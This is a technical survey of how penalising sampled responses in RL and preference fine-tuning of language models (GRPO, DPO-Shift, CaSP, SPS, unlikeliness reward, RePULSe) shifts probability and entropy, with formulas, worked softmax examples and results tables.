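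Chung and colleagues called this committal behaviour when they saw it in bandits with low baselines. With rewards of 1 and 0, training only on correct answers amounts to a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong answers to a baseline of 1. Zhu and colleagues make the related point that penalties stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. In their runs, training only on correct answers produced the largest share of problems where all eight answers were correct. It keeps updating the model on those problems, while GRPO does not.

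Losing one of two correct answers can't lower pass@k on the same problem. The losses in the table are on test problems, where responses were never rewarded or penalised, so they must come from changes that carry over through shared parameters. A model that has become overconfident on its training problems may also settle on an answer too early on new ones.

### When a penalty raises entropy

A small change in the logits changes the entropy H of a softmax by

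ΔH = −Σ_i p_i · (log p_i + H) · Δz_i

This is minus the covariance between a response's log-probability and the change in its logit, with each response weighted by its probability. Entropy falls if the likely responses get the largest logit increases. With free logits and the exact policy gradient, Δz_i is η · p_i · A_i, where A_i is the advantage, so

ΔH = −η · Cov(log p, p · A)

Cui and colleagues derive this relation in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). If the update leaves out the factor p_i, as the natural policy gradient does, the covariance is between log-probability and advantage. In either case, entropy falls when the model's likelier responses have higher advantages, and rises when its rarer responses do.

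The same formula gives the effect of lowering a single response. For the five responses used throughout, H is 1.15. The table shows the first-order change in entropy per unit of step, calculated from the formula.

| Response lowered | Probability | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Second | 0.20 | −0.283 |
| Third | 0.10 | −0.306 |
| Fourth | 0.07 | −0.296 |
| Fifth | 0.03 | −0.261 |

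In this example, entropy rises only when the most probable response is lowered. In any softmax with free logits, a small step that lowers the most probable response never reduces entropy, and one that lowers a response with probability below e^(−H), which is 0.32 here, never increases it. For responses in between, the effect depends on the distribution. This condition is similar to the threshold rule for individual responses, but differs because entropy combines the gains and losses of all responses.

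Whether penalties widen the distribution therefore depends on which answers are wrong. If only the third response is correct, the model's most likely response is wrong, and penalising wrong answers whenever the model gives them raises entropy by an average of 0.031 per sample. If only the first response is correct, every mistake is rare, and the same rule lowers entropy by an average of 0.116. Entropy falls in the second case because the model is narrowing towards the correct answer, so a fall in entropy is not in itself a sign of damage.

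### One formula, opposite conclusions

When a penalty lowers one token's logit, the logits of all the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues attribute the variety they observed to this effect, which they believe moves probability to plausible alternatives and so encourages exploration. Their critics start from the same formula but conclude that the most likely token ends up with nearly all the probability.

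But a token's logit can rise while its probability falls, so the formula doesn't support either conclusion unless we also know the probability of the penalised token.

The formula that Zhu and colleagues analyse also multiplies every push by the token's probability, because they differentiate that probability instead of its logarithm. By this calculation, a wrong token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.0099. The loss they trained with divides by the token's probability at sampling, so the first update pushes the token by 0.99. The two agree when averaged over many samples, because the model produces such a token only once in a hundred times. But the analysis doesn't show how strong the push is when the token is sampled, and those updates concentrate probability most.

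Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this concentration directly in *Beyond the Sampled Token*. They followed Zhu and colleagues' set-up with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and added Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on easier problems. During training, they recorded the average log-probability of the most likely token at each position, of the lower-ranked tokens, and of the tokens the model sampled. Under GRPO, the average for the sampled tokens moved towards the average for the top-ranked ones, so the model was sampling its most likely token more often. Training only on correct answers strengthened this trend, while training only on wrong answers slowed it but did not stop it.

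Peng and colleagues attribute what remained of the trend to the squeezing effect. Their lemma establishes only that penalising another token raises the top token's logit the most, but the token whose logit rises most always gains probability, so the top token must gain. However, a model that learns to avoid mistakes will also become more confident in its correct steps, and the averages don't separate that from squeezing. The ordering of the three methods agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found.

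The concentration matters because it reduces the number of different paths that sampling can reach. If K samples arrive at the same position, the expected number of distinct next tokens is

Σ_v (1 − (1 − p_v)^K)

For the five probabilities in the example, eight samples contain about 3.1 distinct tokens on average. If the first probability rises to 0.90 and the rest shrink in proportion, the average falls to about 1.7.

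Peng and colleagues propose a remedy called Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP). When an answer is correct, CaSP applies part of the upward update to the model's other top-ranked tokens. When an answer is wrong, it strengthens the penalty only if the sampled token was the model's most probable token. Both changes apply only at high-entropy positions, where probability is spread over many tokens. The rule for wrong answers closely follows the threshold rule, because it strengthens the penalty only where penalising a token spreads probability.

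A toy problem illustrates the method. The model picks one of four actions three times, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. Trained with GRPO, the model ended up producing only one of the six. With an added entropy bonus, it found all six, but only 48 per cent of its answers were correct, because the bonus also raised the probability of actions that led to no reward. With CaSP, it kept producing all six and made no mistakes.

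They report that CaSP raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 across six mathematics benchmarks by 17.6 per cent over the base model, and its pass@256 by 4.1 per cent. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains were 9.8 and 1.9 per cent. For Qwen2.5-32B, pass@1 rose by 19.6 per cent and pass@128 by 0.6 per cent. The positive updates also contributed to these gains, so the results don't isolate the effect of the penalties.

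### Anchoring the model to its starting point

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, describe a downward spiral in which rewarding one solution suppresses the valid alternatives, and penalising a mistake then returns probability to the dominant tokens instead of to those alternatives. The alternatives become so rare that the model never samples them again.

Their proofs again treat changes in logits as changes in probability. One proposition states that rewarding a token always lowers the probability of every token that the model did not sample. The proof shows only that the logits of those tokens fall, and in the example a small step that raises the fifth response's probability also raises the second's. Another proposition states that a penalty hardly helps a very rare valid token, because the token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. But when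 a step lowers response k, the log-probability of a very rare response changes by about p_k − S per unit of step, however rare it is. In the example, it rises by 0.18 when the first response is lowered and falls by 0.39 when the fifth is lowered. A rare token's probability can therefore rise or fall quickly in relative terms, depending on which token is penalised. In practice, a penalty may still do little for a very rare token, since even a large relative gain leaves it unlikely to be sampled.

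Wang and colleagues trained three models on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in per cent, as pass@1/pass@K. K was 256 for the three smaller benchmarks and 16 for the other two.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.4 / 71.9 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
| GRPO | 42.7 / 70.6 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
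| GRPO with a KL penalty | 37.8 / 72.9 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
| Negative-sample reinforcement | not tested | 48.6 / 77.4 | not tested |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 43.6 / 73.4 | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

GRPO narrowed the Llama model most, lowering its pass@K by 11 points, compared with 1.4 and 0.4 points for the two Qwen models. Wang and colleagues tried negative-sample reinforcement on only one model, where pass@K was higher than with GRPO and slightly higher than the base model's, which supports Zhu and colleagues on this point. The anchored method did best on both Qwen models. On Llama, it recovered about 3 of the 11 lost points, roughly as many as an ordinary KL penalty did, but with better pass@1.

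The method changes only the updates on wrong answers. It takes the eight most likely tokens under the reference model, removes the penalised token if it is among them, and adds a term that raises the policy's total probability for the rest. If these tokens hold nearly all the remaining probability, raising their total is the same as lowering the penalised token a second time. The weight of the penalty on a token with probability π(y) then becomes approximately

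λ + β · π(y) / Z

where Z is the total probability of the anchor tokens under the reference model, and the main experiments use λ = 1.05 and β = 0.1. While the policy is still close to the reference model, a mistake with a probability of 0.60 gets an extra weight of 0.15, and one with a probability of 0.03 gets only 0.003. So the anchor largely does what CaSP does, by penalising likely mistakes harder. It does more than that only when the policy has moved probability to tokens outside the reference model's top eight.

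Without the anchor term, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9 per cent at pass@1 and 76.3 per cent at pass@K, almost the same as with GRPO. Making every penalty 5 per cent stronger evidently did little harm, although Wang and colleagues take this result as evidence that unguided penalties are destructive.

They also measured entropy directly on Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions. The Llama model's average token entropy was 0.405 after GRPO and 0.485 with the anchor, and the average probability of its top token was 0.878 and 0.849 respectively. During anchored training, entropy recovered after an initial drop, while under GRPO it stayed low. The anchor raised Pass@K from 41.9 to 43.7 per cent, still well below the base model's 48.5. Preserving entropy seems to help, but it doesn't by itself restore the model's ability to solve the problems it has stopped solving.

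### A proof with the wrong sign

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, make squeezing the root cause of lost exploration and offer a proof for whole sequences. They lower the log-probability of one sequence y⁻ by a fixed amount, leave all the others alone and normalise again. Every other sequence then has the new probability

P′(y) = P(y) / (1 + P(y⁻) · (e^η − 1))

With η negative, the denominator is less than 1, so every other sequence becomes more likely. Huo and colleagues make a sign error and conclude that every other sequence becomes less likely. The probabilities would then no longer sum to one, because the penalised sequence also becomes less likely. Their earlier proof for single tokens contains the same mistake.

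The formula describes a logit shift, which can't produce squeezing. A gradient step can, but the effect is noticeable only if one response has a substantial probability. Huo and colleagues' own measurements suggest that whole solutions don't have that much. When the base model always picks the most likely token, its responses on AIME 2024 have an average log-probability of about −124. If that is the sum over tokens, as its size suggests, the probability is about 10⁻⁵⁴. Squeezing is much more plausible at individual tokens, where one option often has most of the probability.

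SPS (Steering Probability Squeezing) alternates GRPO with short phases that raise the probability of some of the model's own earlier responses, preferably unlikely ones. These responses can include wrong answers. The table gives the average pass@128, in per cent, over five sets of competition problems, calculated from the paper's results for three sizes of training set.

| Model and training | 3,000 problems | 5,000 problems | 10,000 problems |
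|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 36.7 | 36.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SPS | 42.0 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 48.0 | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SPS | 50.0 | 48.7 | 51.3 |

The base models scored 40.0 and 34.7 per cent. GRPO therefore narrowed the smaller model a little but greatly widened the larger one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that squeezing generally limits exploration. Huo and colleagues suggest that small models start with sharper distributions. SPS helped the smaller model, beating GRPO in ten of the 15 individual comparisons and tying in the other five. On the larger model it won six, tied three and lost six. Each test problem is worth 3.3 points, so many of the differences are one or two problems.

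It is also unclear how the extra phases could have had much effect. Each consisted of four updates with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a thousandth of the rate used for GRPO. With an optimiser such as Adam, whose steps scale with the learning rate, all four together would move the parameters less than a hundredth as far as one GRPO update.

The direct evidence about squeezing is similarly thin. On AIME 2024, the average log-probability of the model's most predictable responses rose from −124.3 to −122.4 with GRPO and stayed at −124.3 with SPS. On AIME 2025, the paper gives the same value to seven decimal places for GRPO, SPS and a third method, which looks like a copying error. Another test scored how similar a model's solutions were to one another. The base model scored 88.3, compared with 88.2 after GRPO and 86.8 after SPS, so by this measure GRPO did not reduce variety.

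### Can longer training bring rare solutions back?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that reinforcement learning narrows a model first and widens it later. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where, for example, a program checks the final answer.) In the first stage, the model mostly samples options it already favours. Training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, while the best option, if it is rare, hardly changes or even loses probability. In the second stage, the favoured options have almost stopped gaining probability. When the model occasionally samples the best option, that option earns an above-average reward and takes probability from them.

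Their theorem for the average change in the logit of token v is

η · π(v) · [ (1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ_{u≠v} π(u) · A(u) ]

The advantages average to zero under the policy, so the bracket reduces to A(v). The result is the factor p_a · (r_a − J), which causes the gravity wells that Mei and colleagues describe. The earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 shows both stages, since the response with reward 1 gains probability only after the response with reward 0 has disappeared.

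The second stage can be extremely slow. With exact gradients and only the two good responses left, raising the best response's probability from 0.05 to 0.50 takes about 62 units of training, measured as step size times number of steps. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.50 takes about 2,500. In practice, the model may not sample the best response at all in that time.

The second stage also requires the rare option to be better than the most likely one. Two complete, correct solutions earn the same reward, so once the wrong answers have gone, nothing raises the probability of the rarer solution again. Two tokens can differ in value even if both can lead to correct answers, because a token's value is the chance that a response continuing from it will be correct. Longer training could therefore recover a rare first step that leads to correct answers more reliably than the usual one.

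Yao and colleagues recommend training for longer, using only the responses with below-average rewards. They call this GRPO-N and report that it performs competitively with GRPO while keeping most of the base model's variety. One advantage they describe is that GRPO-N never rewards faulty code that the model later corrects in the same response, whereas GRPO rewards the whole response, including the faulty code.

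Zhu and colleagues found that long training on wrong answers alone eventually made their model worse, which seems to contradict this advice. A difference between the two methods may explain this result. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, GRPO gives them zero advantage, so GRPO-N ignores them. Zhu and colleagues' method penalises all eight. When the model gives correct answers practically no probability, the effects of these penalties cancel on average and leave mainly noise. This explanation is untested, because no experiment has compared the two methods on this point.

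### How likely were the penalised answers?

Settling the dispute requires knowing how probable the penalised tokens were when the model produced them, which none of the measurements above isolates. Peng and colleagues averaged over all sampled tokens, whether the answer was right or wrong. Wang and colleagues measured the top token's probability, and Huo and colleagues measured the model's most predictable responses.

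After GRPO, the top token's average probability is 0.88, which serves as a rough guide to what happens. When the top token is that likely, lowering the probability of any other token raises only the top one. Most tokens in a wrong answer were the top choice at their position, and a penalty pushes each of them down weakly, which spreads a little probability to other tokens. The occasional unusual token gets a push several times as strong, which concentrates probability on the top token. These effects would cancel on average if success didn't depend on the choice of token. Because it does, the net effect depends on whether failures tend to come from choosing the top token or from departing from it. Penalties should sharpen the distribution on problems the model usually solves, where departures are the likelier cause of failure, and widen it on problems the model usually gets wrong. Sorting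 the training problems by success rate and tracking entropy separately for each group would test this.

Zhou and colleagues object that penalties achieve little unless the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. The results for Qwen models on MATH fit this objection, since the base model already solved 97 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts. The failure of penalty-only training in Hu and colleagues' single-problem experiments on small models fits it too. The AIME results fit less well, because the base model solved these problems only 6.1 per cent of the time, and training on wrong answers raised this to 10.0 per cent, about as much as GRPO did.

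A solution can be very unlikely as a whole even when each of its steps is among the model's likely choices. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of reference solutions to 1,000 MATH problems and checked its prediction for each next token. The model ranked the correct token first 84 per cent of the time and in its top eight 97 per cent of the time. (They treat the other 16 per cent as valid reasoning that a model loses if it always follows its first choice, but a different first choice may only word the same step differently.) Zhou and colleagues' objection is therefore weaker for tokens than for whole answers. Penalising a likely wrong token can noticeably raise the probability of a correct one that is already the second or third choice, but it can do little for a step that the model would almost never produce.

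## How can samples and their weights be chosen to limit these effects?

Penalising a rare response can concentrate probability on the most likely one, so many remedies adjust how strongly training changes the probability of rare responses. Others keep part of the distribution fixed, change the gradient, or search for bad outputs that the model seldom produces.

### Weakening the push on rejected responses

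In preference training, a simple change is to multiply the rejected response's part of the DPO loss by a factor f:

loss = −log σ( β · [ρ₊ − f · ρ₋] )

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the differences in log-probability between the current model and the reference model, for the preferred and the rejected response. Ordinary DPO has f = 1. DPO-Shift uses a value below 1 for every pair, either fixed or moving gradually towards or away from 1 during training. The gate of Mouiche and Bahi instead computes a separate factor for each pair:

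f = σ( 50 · (s − 0.10) )

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The factor is nearly 1 when s is 0.30, exactly 0.5 when s is 0.10, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. A second version replaces s with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and lowers the threshold to 0.005, so a few very unlikely tokens can trigger it. With these settings its factor never drops below 0.44.

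The softmax arithmetic supports scaling the downward push on rejected responses by a factor that depends on probability. Suppose five responses have probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03, and the third is preferred. If the fifth is rejected, a DPO step raises the preferred response's probability by 0.093 per unit of step size, and halving the downward push increases that gain to 0.107. If the first is rejected, the gain is 0.150, and halving the downward push reduces it to 0.136, because pushing down the most probable response raises all the others. In a single softmax, weakening the push helps the preferred response only if the pair's two probabilities add up to less than S, the sum of the squared probabilities of all the responses, so a constant factor also weakens the penalties that raise its probability.

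Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for real networks. One step of DPO-Shift leaves the preferred response more likely than one step of DPO would when the gradients of the two responses have a positive inner product, and less likely when the inner product is negative. For Llama 3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, it was positive for 71.4 per cent of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The drawback is a smaller gap between the two responses, which the same theorem predicts for 81.7 per cent of the pairs.

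Training can fail if the factor f is even slightly above 1. With f fixed at 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. At that value, if both log-probabilities fall by 20, the bracket in the loss rises by 1, so training can reduce the loss just by making both responses less likely. With f at 0.95, the same fall reduces the bracket by 1.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M with the Anthropic-HH dataset. The table gives average changes in log-probability. IPO and Cal-DPO are variants of DPO that train toward a fixed gap or fixed rewards instead of an ever larger gap.

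| Training | Gap between the responses | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate (average token) | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| DPO with the gate (unlikely tokens) | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |
| DPO-Shift with the gate (average token) | +8.47 | +1.23 | −1.65 |

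The gate worked where DPO-Shift hardly helped, but Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate. So limiting the total downward push on probabilities may matter more than detecting which responses have become rare.

The gate adds less than 5 per cent to training time, but it can weaken the penalty too much. In one LLaMA-7B run that combined the gate with two-sided supervised training, the log-probability of the rejected responses rose by 2.17, probably because raising the probability of the preferred responses also raised that of the rejected ones.

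The size of the benefit is uncertain. Plain DPO lowers the preferred responses by 11.90 in the paper's main experiment but by only 4.84 in its sensitivity tests, which supposedly use the same training budget. The gate turns the fall into a rise in both cases. The evidence that the gated models write better answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged answers to 30 prompts in 32 comparisons, and the gated version's win rate ranged from 52.0 to 68.7 per cent. With 30 prompts, the standard error of one win rate is about 9 points, and the comparisons share prompts and baselines, so they are not independent.

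DPO-Shift looked better in its own paper. With a factor of 0.95, the model's perplexity on preferred test responses (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) was 4.5, against 19.0 after DPO. The effect on answer quality was less clear. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on each of two models and scored the answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. On Llama 3-8B, seven settings beat DPO, and the best scored 6.74 against DPO's 6.51. On Qwen 2-7B, three settings beat DPO, and the best scored 7.04 against 6.88. However, choosing the best of 16 settings would produce some improvement by chance.

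*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* uses nearly the same idea as the gate, but for models that process images. Its "cooling weight" depends on the average log-probability of the rejected response's tokens and can fall to zero. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than most in this research, the full method reached 74.6 per cent accuracy on the MMMU benchmark and 89.6 per cent on MMBench, compared with 71.1 and 84.9 per cent for DPO.

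The full method also changes the supervised phase and favours rejected responses that the model wrote itself, so these scores don't show the effect of the cooling weight alone, although the paper attributes most of the gain to that weight. The supervised phase is supposed to stop rejected responses from becoming too unlikely too early, but its formula, as printed, penalises the model when those responses are too likely, which would have the opposite effect.

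### Giving rare correct answers more weight

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied correct answers that stay rare. They used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The trained model did considerably better than the original with 1 to 16 attempts per theorem (pass@1 to pass@16), but worse with several hundred. Among the correct proofs in each group, those that were most probable at the start had usually become more probable by the end of training, while the least probable almost never had.

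He et al. suspect that the optimiser causes the bias towards likely proofs, because the GRPO objective doesn't favour them. But the softmax gradient is enough to produce this bias. In the earlier example where the first and fifth of the five responses were correct, it lowered the fifth's log-probability by 0.088 per unit of step size. Whole responses are often too improbable for this effect to matter, but the Lean model evidently wrote some short proofs repeatedly, so it could matter for those.

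Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, multiplies the reward of a correct proof by

1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G

where G is the size of the group, and the rank is 0 for the group's likeliest response and G − 1 for its least likely. The likeliest response, if correct, earns 0.75 and the least likely nearly 1, while wrong proofs still earn 0. Suppose that in a group of four only the likeliest and the least likely responses are correct. Plain GRPO gives both an advantage of +1. The new reward changes these to +0.77 and +1.21.

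This adjustment weakens the bias but doesn't always reverse it. In the five-response example, with rewards of 0.75 and 1 for the two correct responses, the fifth response's log-probability still falls, by 0.056 instead of 0.088. An update can also lower the probability of a correct sample, although He and colleagues state that correctness still determines the direction of the change. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct, the mean reward is about 0.84, so the most likely proof, with a reward of 0.75, gets a negative advantage. Such penalties may help explain why, in one run, the number of different proofs fell at first and later recovered.

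A second remedy is to make more than one update on each batch. The first update can push likely proofs past the clipping limit, so that later updates come mostly from the rarer ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each run solved in a single pass through the data, with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Training | Updates per batch | KL coefficient | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
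| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

On 200 held-out theorems, the new reward clearly improved the success rate with many attempts and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The reward takes very little compute. Each additional update per batch adds about 70 seconds to a training step of about 190 seconds, and training became unstable with four updates per batch. In a larger run, pass@128 on the held-out theorems was 88.8 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent before training and 87.5 per cent for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned version of the same model. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark, DeepSeek's version scored slightly higher, at 51.2 per cent compared with 50.6 per cent.

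The unlikeliness reward compares whole responses and favours rare correct ones, while *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* reduces the weight of rare tokens within each response. Training could use both, though they would partly cancel out when a correct response is rare because of one unusual token. If the model never samples a correct answer, neither method helps, and training requires a supplied solution, such as a self-explanation.

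### Anchoring part of the distribution

Another approach adds a term to the loss that pulls some probabilities back towards a desired value. The simplest such term in preference training is a supervised loss on the preferred response. It adds little computation because DPO already computes that response's log-probability. In a single softmax, it has the opposite effect to squeezing because, among the other responses, it lowers the logits of the most likely ones the most.

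The supervised term directly affects only contexts that occur in the preferred response, so in the Canberra and Sydney example it doesn't directly change the probabilities of the words that follow "Sydney". It also allows all other responses, including good ones, to lose probability. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, filtering the pairs by CHES score worked better than adding the supervised term.

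Cal-DPO sets target implicit rewards of +½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one, and penalises the model for deviating from them. With β at 0.1, these targets correspond to log-probability changes of +5 and −5. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by more than 5, the penalty pushes it back up, which limits the downward push. The penalty sets no targets for unrelated responses.

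In reinforcement learning, the usual anchor is a KL penalty, which subtracts κ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the expected reward. If training could reach the exact optimum, the resulting policy would be

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / κ )

Two responses with equal rewards would keep their original ratio. If the first and fifth of the five responses were both correct, their ratio would stay at 20 to 1, while the wrong ones would become less likely relative to both. In theory, the penalty therefore preserves the variety of correct answers, but it doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

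In practice, the KL penalty protects rare responses only weakly. If the fifth response's probability drops from 0.03 to almost 0 and the others gain in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.03. With κ at 0.1, losing this response reduces the reward by 0.003, while a correct answer earns 1. The pull back towards the original probability also contains the response's current probability p as a factor, so it weakens as the response becomes rarer. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), would grow without limit as the response disappeared, but estimating it requires samples from the starting model.

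He and colleagues tested the usual KL penalty on its own, raising its coefficient from 0.02 to 0.10. The success rate with many attempts no longer fell, but it was not much higher than the starting model's, and the rarest correct proofs still seldom gained probability. A KL penalty can also lower pass@1, as it did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

### Replacing the softmax gradient

Weights and anchors leave the softmax gradient as it is, including the factor p that weakens the push on rare responses. The natural policy gradient removes this factor. With free logits, it changes the log-probability of a response with advantage A by η · A, to first order. Mei and colleagues derive the same kind of update by dropping the factor p, and they identify it as mirror descent with a KL penalty. Its exact form is

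π′(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( η · r(y) )

The earlier example had three responses with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and an expected reward of 0.65. The table compares the two gradients and gives changes in log-probability to first order, per unit of step size.

| Response | Probability | Advantage | Change with the ordinary gradient | Change with the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.35 | −0.042 | +0.35 |
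| Decent | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.053 | +0.15 |
| Useless | 0.20 | −0.65 | −0.189 | −0.65 |

The best response now gains probability instead of losing it, and its relative gain is the largest. A full step of size 1 raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.068. The decent response also gains at first, from 0.75 to 0.83, because the useless one loses so much.

The long-run difference is larger. With only the best and the decent response left, raising the best response's probability from 0.05 to 0.50 takes about 15 units of training with the natural gradient and 62 with the ordinary gradient. If the probability starts at 0.001, it takes about 35 and 2,500. A unit of training isn't quite the same for both methods, but the natural gradient's time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the best response's starting probability.

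Calculating the natural gradient exactly isn't feasible for a language model because it requires inverting the Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how strongly each pair of parameters jointly affects the model's probabilities, and for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries. Sampling is also difficult because the method divides each sample's push by its probability. A response with an advantage of 0.35 and a probability of 0.001 would get a weight of 350 the few times the model produced it.

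Even an exact calculation would not reproduce the table, because responses share parameters and their log-probabilities cannot all change independently. The natural gradient gives the fit to the advantages that is closest on average over the model's own samples. A response with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.001 in that average, so the fit can be poor for that response with little effect on the average.

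Mei and colleagues propose replacing the softmax with the escort transform, which turns a list of numbers θ into probabilities by

π(a) = |θ_a|^m / Σ_b |θ_b|^m

with m at least 1. The factor p in the gradient becomes p^(1 − 1/m), which is √p for m = 2 and disappears for m = 1. With m = 2, the chain rule gives a first-order change in each log-probability of 4 · A / ‖θ‖² per unit of step. This is proportional to the advantage, as with the natural gradient, and it would explain why Mei and colleagues found that m = 2 and mirror descent performed similarly. On the three-armed bandit where they had mapped a softmax gravity well, the escort policies did not get stuck.

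A smaller m also raises the bound on the remaining error, which grows with K^(1/m), where K is the number of options. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this factor is 224 for m = 2 and 50,000 for m = 1. Converting a pretrained model by setting θ to exp(z/m), where z is the old logit, wouldn't help, because the probabilities would be the same for every setting of the network's weights, and so would the gradient with respect to those weights. The network would have to learn to produce θ directly.

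### Searching for rare bad outputs

All these methods are meant to limit the side effects of penalising rare responses, but sometimes the aim is to make a rare response even rarer. A harmful answer that a model gives once in a million times will still reach users if the model answers billions of queries. Such an answer almost never appears in fresh samples, so ordinary reinforcement learning soon stops penalising it.

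Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose a method called RePULSe that looks for these outputs. It trains a second language model to imitate the distribution

q(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( −b · r(y) )

where b is a positive constant, so outputs with low rewards become more common but those that the main model is likelier to produce still come up more often. Each training step combines an ordinary REINFORCE update on the main model's own samples with an update that lowers the log-probability of outputs drawn approximately from q.

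Zhao and colleagues first tried this with DistilGPT2, a small model, on the prompt "This man is a". They limited outputs to two tokens so they could calculate the total probability of swear words and similar terms exactly. Ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level. Average reward was nearly the same for all methods.

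When models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters were trained on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts, RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of very low-reward outputs. For the smaller model, this held only where such outputs were rare. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with adversarial suffixes, but that test used only ten prompts.

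RePULSe should have the squeezing problem. With free logits, its additional term changes response y's logit by an average of a · (π(y) − q(y)), where a is the term's weight. The logits of good responses, which have almost no probability under q, therefore rise in proportion to their current probability. If the fifth of the five responses is the only bad one, this has the same effect as lowering it directly, so only the first response gains probability. Fresh sampling would make this update only 3 per cent of the time, but RePULSe makes it at every step, even after the bad response has almost no probability left.

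The KL penalty probably limits the damage. Zhao and colleagues used fairly strong penalties for the two larger models and included them in the return, so a large distortion of the distribution should have lowered the measured return. This evidence is indirect because a model can lose some variety without much effect on reward or KL divergence. A better test would measure entropy and the top token's probability on harmless prompts, with and without the additional term. Adding a gate would not be a good solution because it would weaken the penalties that RePULSe is meant to apply to rare outputs.

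RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step, because both models generate samples. In the main comparisons, Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of samples, so the main model got half as many updates with RePULSe. This made little difference under strong KL penalties, where training was close to convergence. With weaker penalties, ordinary methods that had run for twice as many passes did much better. The second model also learns to produce harmful text, so a capable version would be dangerous if it leaked.

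### What to measure during training

The loss and the gap between preferred and rejected responses can both improve while the distribution deteriorates. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* recommends tracking the log-probabilities of held-out positive and negative responses and using them to decide when to stop training. Developers can also check each penalised token with almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed the full next-token distribution. The share of penalised tokens with probabilities below e^(−H), the threshold from the previous section, would show how often penalties are likely to narrow the distribution.

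Log-probabilities can still mislead, as they did in the refusal experiments, so developers should also check fresh samples. For each of the main failures, the table lists a quantity worth logging and the remedy with the best evidence so far.

| Failure | What to log | Warning sign | Remedy with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training keeps penalising responses that are already rare | Probability of the penalised samples, averaged per token | It keeps falling while the mode gains | The gate for preference pairs; TOPR's fading weights for old samples |
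| Correct or preferred responses lose probability | Their log-probability on held-out prompts | It falls while the loss or reward improves | For pairs of similar refusals, filtering by CHES score; for GRPO, softer penalties on tokens shared with correct answers |
| The model settles on one solution and loses the others | Probability of the mode, and pass@k for large k | The mode rises on problems that the model often gets wrong | The unlikeliness reward, with a stronger KL penalty |
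| Penalties break up good behaviour and the text turns into nonsense | Entropy | It rises steeply | For search agents, a penalty on falling likelihoods of good responses |
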